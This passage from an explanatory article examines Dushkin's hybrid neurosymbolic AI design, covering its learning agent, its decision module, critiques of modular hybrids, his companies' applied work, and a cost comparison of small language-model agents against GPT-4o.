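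In Dushkin's design, programmers may write the meanings of the link types into the agent's code, and the teacher supplies the words "slug" and "snail". A test that rules out meanings supplied from outside may be too strict, since a boy also learns words from his grandmother and nobody doubts that he understands them. But the boy arrives in the garden already knowing what it is like to touch something or be bitten. The robot has readings from a gripper, and the two sides disagree about whether those could ever play the same role as that experience.

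### What language models do to the argument

Writing soon after the release of GPT-3, Dushkin and Stepankov call the handling of context an unsolved problem and say that nobody has yet implemented common sense. They add that this is gradually changing because of GPT-3, but they still consider the problem open, partly because developers design current systems for one applied task, which makes them narrow from the start.

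Language models weaken the argument Dushkin and his co-author made in 2021 that, without an understanding of general meaning, engineers could build only narrow systems. A current language model can identify a slug in a photograph and answer questions about how slugs differ from snails or whether they bite, though nobody designed it for slugs. Either such models understand, in which case understanding does not require a separate symbolic memory, or they don't, in which case a system can be broad without understanding. In both cases, the 2021 argument no longer supports Dushkin's agent.

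The first possibility is hard to dismiss on the slug story's own terms. The story describes a child's semantic network as made of living neurons and adds that the substrate does not matter, so associations in a language model's weights ought to count as well. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* goes further and argues that language models fatally undermine Searle's thought experiment. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* is more cautious and leaves open whether neural networks will be sufficient on their own for a cognitive architecture.

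The agent would still be useful in one respect, because it is supposed to learn from every encounter and store the result where a person can find and change it. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, and correcting a single belief in them is awkward. Developers often get around this by giving the model notes or a database to consult, which adds an external memory without the rest of Dushkin's design. Dushkin himself now works with language models, and the newest article in MEPhI's list compares lightweight language-model agents with GPT-4o in academic work.

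### How the agent chooses

Dushkin and Stepankov call their 2021 article theoretical and offer the architecture as a draft for experts to discuss and test. They report no experiment, and neither do Dushkin and colleagues in 2022. So there are no results showing whether an agent that asks about slugs learns faster or makes better decisions than one that only sees labelled pictures.

They also leave open whether the agent's Decision-Making Center should select the best response by symbolic inference or by "any sort of emotional simulation", and say this still needs investigation. They later give a symbolic inference engine as an example of how to build the Center, but don't rule out emotional simulation.

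Dushkin and Stepankov do not describe emotional simulation, and that is the most serious gap for anyone who wants readable reasons. Suppose the robot picks the slug off the sorrel. If it decided by inference, the trace would list facts such as "slugs are safe to touch" and "the gardener wants the sorrel intact", and the gardener could object to any of them. If it decided by emotional simulation, it might have computed 0.6 for curiosity and 0.5 for disgust and acted on the larger number. The engineer could print those numbers too, but the gardener would have no stated reason to dispute. Vinnik, who also favours a hybrid, interprets emotions as an analogue form of representation. A mechanism of that kind would replace the inference trace with graded quantities.

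Inference would not be enough by itself either. Logic can establish which responses the facts allow, but to choose the best one the agent needs a ranking of outcomes, and the paper gives none. If a neural network learned this ranking from data, the most important step would be opaque again. And if the gardener asks the robot why it did something, the answer comes through the Linguistic Processor, which is a neural network in the paper's example, so the spoken explanation could be wrong even when the trace is correct.

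### Separate modules or one system

Some researchers would object to the layout itself. In Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*, Asim Munawar of IBM calls hybrids in which separate neural and symbolic systems communicate "not the right approach". IBM has worked instead on logical neural networks, which have no separate symbolic part and can learn new rules through training. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which presents a software framework for general AI, makes the milder criticism that developers usually connect advanced symbolic systems to deep networks only shallowly.

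A remark by LeCun in the same magazine article explains a drawback of keeping the network separate from the inference engine. The procedure that trains a network sends the output error backwards through every stage. Each stage must therefore be differentiable, meaning that a small change in its input produces a calculable change in its output. A rule that either fires or doesn't is not differentiable. If the robot damages the sorrel because its network mistook a leaf for a slug, the training procedure cannot pass the error back through the inference engine to the network.

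Schmid, in *Hybridization Beyond Modularity*, a 2026 paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, classifies the alternatives to separate modules. In "unified" systems, one component does both the symbolic and the neural processing. These include logical neural networks, systems based on fuzzy logic (where "slugs are harmless" can be true to degree 0.8), and language models that take in facts from a knowledge base as numerical representations. "Transformational" systems translate between symbolic and neural forms. Some translate in only one direction, like TREPAN, a 1990s method that extracts a readable decision tree from a trained network, and others translate in both.

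*Computational Concept of the Psyche* (2026) describes a design in which an agent can hold its model of the world as either a neural network or a readable graph of weighted statements, and can translate knowledge between them. The paper points to Pedro Domingos's "tensor logic", a language that can express both forms. Both this agent and Dushkin's keep a long-term log of experience, but in Dushkin's, what the recognition network has learned about slugs stays in the network, and the memory receives only the result.

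Munawar speaks for a company that built one of the rivals, but the three most readable systems in Zhang and Sheng's survey were all logical neural networks, which gives his view some support. Schmid disagrees with him about modules, and leaves them out of the classification because he considers modularity a universal principle of complex AI systems such as AlphaGo and ChatGPT. Modules are also practical for a design as unfinished as Dushkin's, since a developer could install a current language model as the Linguistic Processor without changing the memory.

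The teacher can partly make up for the separation between the recognition network and the inference engine. If the robot calls a leaf a slug and the gardener corrects it, the correction gives the network a new labelled example without passing backwards through the inference engine. Schmid acknowledges that his taxonomy does not explicitly cover learning through dialogue with a person, which is the most distinctive feature of Dushkin's agent. But Dushkin and Stepankov were not the first to explore this kind of learning. Schmid cites 2019 work on it by Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell.

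## Hybrid AI in Dushkin's companies, teaching and talks

A working product built on the hybrid paradigm could supply some of the evidence missing from Dushkin and Stepankov's theoretical papers. The obvious places to look for one are the two firms connected with Dushkin.

### The two companies

The Artificial Intelligence Agency did at least have people designing hybrids. Dushkin and his three co-authors all gave it as their affiliation in their 2022 article on associative memory. They wanted software to process language on two levels, with deep neural networks at the bottom and semantic networks and ontologies (formal catalogues of concepts and how they relate) above them. But the article is a mathematical description, and they declared no financial interest in the materials or methods. If the agency had been selling the memory, they would probably have had an interest to declare, but such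 declarations are routine, so this is only a hint that it wasn't.

By July 2025 the agency was advertising more ordinary services. Its website called it a leading Russian agency for bringing AI into businesses and training their staff to use it, according to *Contacts, activities, companies, branches, online stores aiagency.ru*, an automated directory entry and a weak source. That description would fit a firm that sets up chatbots as well as one that writes rule bases. The directory also lists a related site for an eight-week course for managers and specialists on introducing and managing AI. The agency may well run the course, since the course site has "AI Agency" in its title, but the listing is weak evidence of a connection because the related sites also include a hat seller and a dental clinic. The entry doesn't show whether Dushkin still worked at the agency.

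No test result, contract or customer's statement has come to light for the agency's work, and for A-Ya Expert not even a product.

A good score alone would not show how much the hybrid design contributed either. Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm buys an assistant that answers employees' questions about leave, built from a language model and a base of the firm's leave rules, and the seller reports 190 correct answers out of 200. To measure what the rules add, someone has to remove them and ask the same 200 questions again. If the language model gets 188 right on its own, the rule base has added two correct answers, and the firm must pay someone to maintain it. Dushkin and colleagues acknowledge this cost, calling such models laborious to build and hard to keep current.

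### Buildings and vehicles

Most of Dushkin's applied work on record comes from other firms. In 2017 he co-wrote a paper for a forum in Nizhny Novgorod on moving from the "safe" to the "smart" city, and he later cited it in *Why the Future is with Hybrid AI Systems*. *A Set-Theoretic Model of the Functional Approach* (2019) lists him as deputy general director of VoisLink, a Moscow company, where he was responsible for intelligent transport systems and for "Safe City", a Russian scheme that connects cameras, sensors and emergency services.

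That article is about buildings, despite the job title, and he continued to work on the subject for at least two more years. *Mathematical justification for "functional conversion" of technical systems* (Dushkin and Andronov, 2020) sets out the mathematics for reorganising a technical system along the same lines, again with intelligent buildings as the example. In 2021 he and Mohov, who worked at a Moscow university of civil engineering, published a computing model for managing such buildings. Dushkin's affiliation this time was Rostelematika, a company in Nizhny Novgorod.

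The 2021 model relies on functional programming, a style in which a program consists mainly of functions that always return the same output for the same input. If a detector reports smoke in an office block, the controller has to choose a scenario, perhaps to stop the lifts, unlock the doors and light the stairs. This choice can be a function of the readings, so the same readings always lead to the same scenario. Reading a detector is not a function of this kind, because the result can change from one moment to the next. Unlocking a door isn't either, because it changes something outside the program, and programmers call such a change a side effect.

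In *Distributed computing model for the organization of a software environment*, Dushkin and Mohov (2021) enclose unpredictable operations and side effects in "monads", constructs that keep track of such operations and control how their results reach the rest of the program. An engineer can then test the choice of scenario on made-up readings, without needing a real fire.

This is good engineering but not hybrid AI, because functional programming is a way of organising software and belongs to neither of Dushkin's paradigms. The explicit scenarios are closer to the symbolic side. Adding a neural network that looks for smoke in camera images, and treating its output as one more unpredictable input, would create a hybrid much like the junction controller, but the functional approach doesn't require this.

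It is harder to tell whether the transport paper involves hybrid AI. MEPhI lists *Transforming the Field of Mobility Through Intellectualized V2X Interaction*, ten pages from 2024. V2X, or "vehicle to everything", means radio messages between a vehicle and things around it, such as traffic lights and other vehicles. In the common standards, a vehicle broadcasts its position, speed and heading up to ten times a second. No copy of the paper's text has been found, and "intellectualized" could refer to a hybrid, a plain neural network or a set of rules.

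V2X makes a hybrid less necessary at a junction. A bus that broadcasts its route number and position gives the controller facts its rules can use directly, without a camera or a neural network, and an ambulance can identify itself in the same way. Cameras and neural networks would still have to detect pedestrians, cyclists and old cars without transmitters. The controller would also need protection against drivers who falsely broadcast that they are ambulances. Cryptographic signatures can provide much of that protection, using exact procedures that don't have to learn from data.

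MEPhI also credits Dushkin with expert work on federal projects that develop technology for government agencies. It doesn't name the projects, so this is evidence of his experience but not of hybrid AI in use.

### Small language models against GPT-4o

In September 2025 Dushkin presented a report at Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures, a conference on AI designs that borrow from minds and brains. It appeared in 2026 as a ten-page paper, *Cost-Efficient Distributed AI Architectures*. The full title compares "lightweight LLM agents" with "GPT-4o monoliths" in academic workflows. A lightweight large language model (LLM) has fewer weights than a large one and costs less to run. In a monolith, one large model does the whole job. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so even a clear result against it would need repeating with newer models.

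The paper's text has not surfaced, which leaves its tasks, the organisation of its agents and its scores unknown. The economics of such a comparison are easy to work out, though, with invented numbers. Suppose a student wants a survey of forty articles, and GPT-4o can read them and write it at a cost of 1. A small model costs a tenth as much per word. But the small agents process more words in total, because one summarises each article, another merges the summaries, and another checks the result against the originals. If together they process four times as many words, the survey costs

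4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

Some of the cheap surveys will be unusable. If that happens one time in five and the student has GPT-4o redo the work, the average cost rises to

0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

The group remains cheaper until 60% of its surveys need redoing. This assumes that GPT-4o always succeeds and that the student can spot a bad survey at no cost. The second assumption is weaker, since an invented reference looks just like a real one. A published saving would therefore mean little without reporting how many errors got through and how much time people spent checking.

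Checking references would also be a useful task for a symbolic component. If the system looked up every reference in a library catalogue and a fixed rule removed any without a match, the rule would help determine the result, and the system would be neurosymbolic even under the strict definition that Mättas, Järv and Tammet use. If the agents pass text to one another and do nothing else, however, the system only divides work among neural networks.

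The title suggests the latter, since both sides of the comparison include language models and the stated aim is to save money. In his earlier papers, Dushkin wanted understanding and readable reasons. Replacing a large network with several small ones does not guarantee either. An engineer could read the messages between the agents, which would help somewhat in finding where an error entered, but still could not see how a network produced each message.

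If so, he has moved away from the 2021 design, though his interest in agents is not entirely new. His reply to Marcus cites two textbooks on multi-agent systems, by Gerhard Weiss and Michael Wooldridge, and a Ukrainian paper on modelling distributed intelligent systems with agents. In that tradition, an agent may run on rules, a neural network or both. Dividing a job among agents is therefore compatible with the hybrid paradigm, but someone still has to add the symbolic part.

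### Courses, talks and press comments

MEPhI lists five courses for Dushkin: functional programming, game theory, numerical methods, practical research training and a term project on designing cybernetic systems. None has AI in its title, although a student could presumably build a hybrid for the term project. MEPhI also lists him in its centre for "top-level" AI programmes, and in July 2025 he completed a 92-hour course at ITMO University on leading such a programme. He may therefore have some influence over how MEPhI teaches AI, but nothing in the course list suggests that he has used it to promote hybrids.

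Dushkin presented the hybrid paradigm to other researchers in *Towards AGI* (2021), a conference paper he wrote alone. The paper proposes a cognitive architecture based on "hybrid and bionic principles", according to its subtitle. There is no known public lecture, interview or article on Habr, a Russian website popular with programmers, in which he makes the case to a general audience.

The reply to Marcus may be the nearest thing to one, because the journal that probably published it covers economics, not computing. Judging by its reference list, its argument may differ somewhat from that of the later papers. The list includes a magazine article about American military funding for making AI's decisions explainable and a report on how expert systems explain their reasoning. It also includes a 2017 paper by Huang and colleagues on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input, often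 too slight for a person to notice, that cause a neural network to make errors. The 2017 paper on Schema Networks, also listed, describes a system that learned explicit causes and effects in a video game and could then handle altered versions of it.

So Dushkin probably had reliability in mind when he answered Marcus. By 2022 he and his colleagues were writing that developers can make a black box as accurate as they need, and that the difficulty is interpreting its decisions. If that is true, developers don't need a hybrid to reduce errors, and the case for one depends on explanation. The adversarial attacks he had cited earlier are a reason to doubt the claim, because a network can score well on ordinary test images and still fail on an image someone has deliberately altered.

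Dushkin's press comments in 2026 are about topics other than hybrid AI. On 10 June, RT (2026) reported in *Professor Dushkin: Users More Often Turn to AI with Personal Questions* that he put personal matters at 55% of requests to AI agents in 2025 and work at 30%. RT gave no source for the figures. He explained that an agent, unlike a chatbot, plans a sequence of actions, carries them out and corrects the plan based on the results. This description does not specify whether an agent uses symbols, neural networks or both.

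On 27 August, Dushkin told the state broadcaster's news site that robots would not replace people. He said they would work mainly where human biology makes it impossible or very hard for people to go, such as Mars (Petrov, 2026, *AI Systems Developer: Robots Will Not Replace Humans*).

Dushkin's remark about "magical thinking", which Govorit Moskva reported on 23 September, concerned workers who fear the AI they help to build. The station was following up a *Financial Times* report on psychological strain among AI staff who believe their work may seriously endanger society. Dushkin said an engineering education does not protect against such thinking. He also said companies should offer their staff psychological support, citing the people who label training data, some of whom have to look at illegal images.
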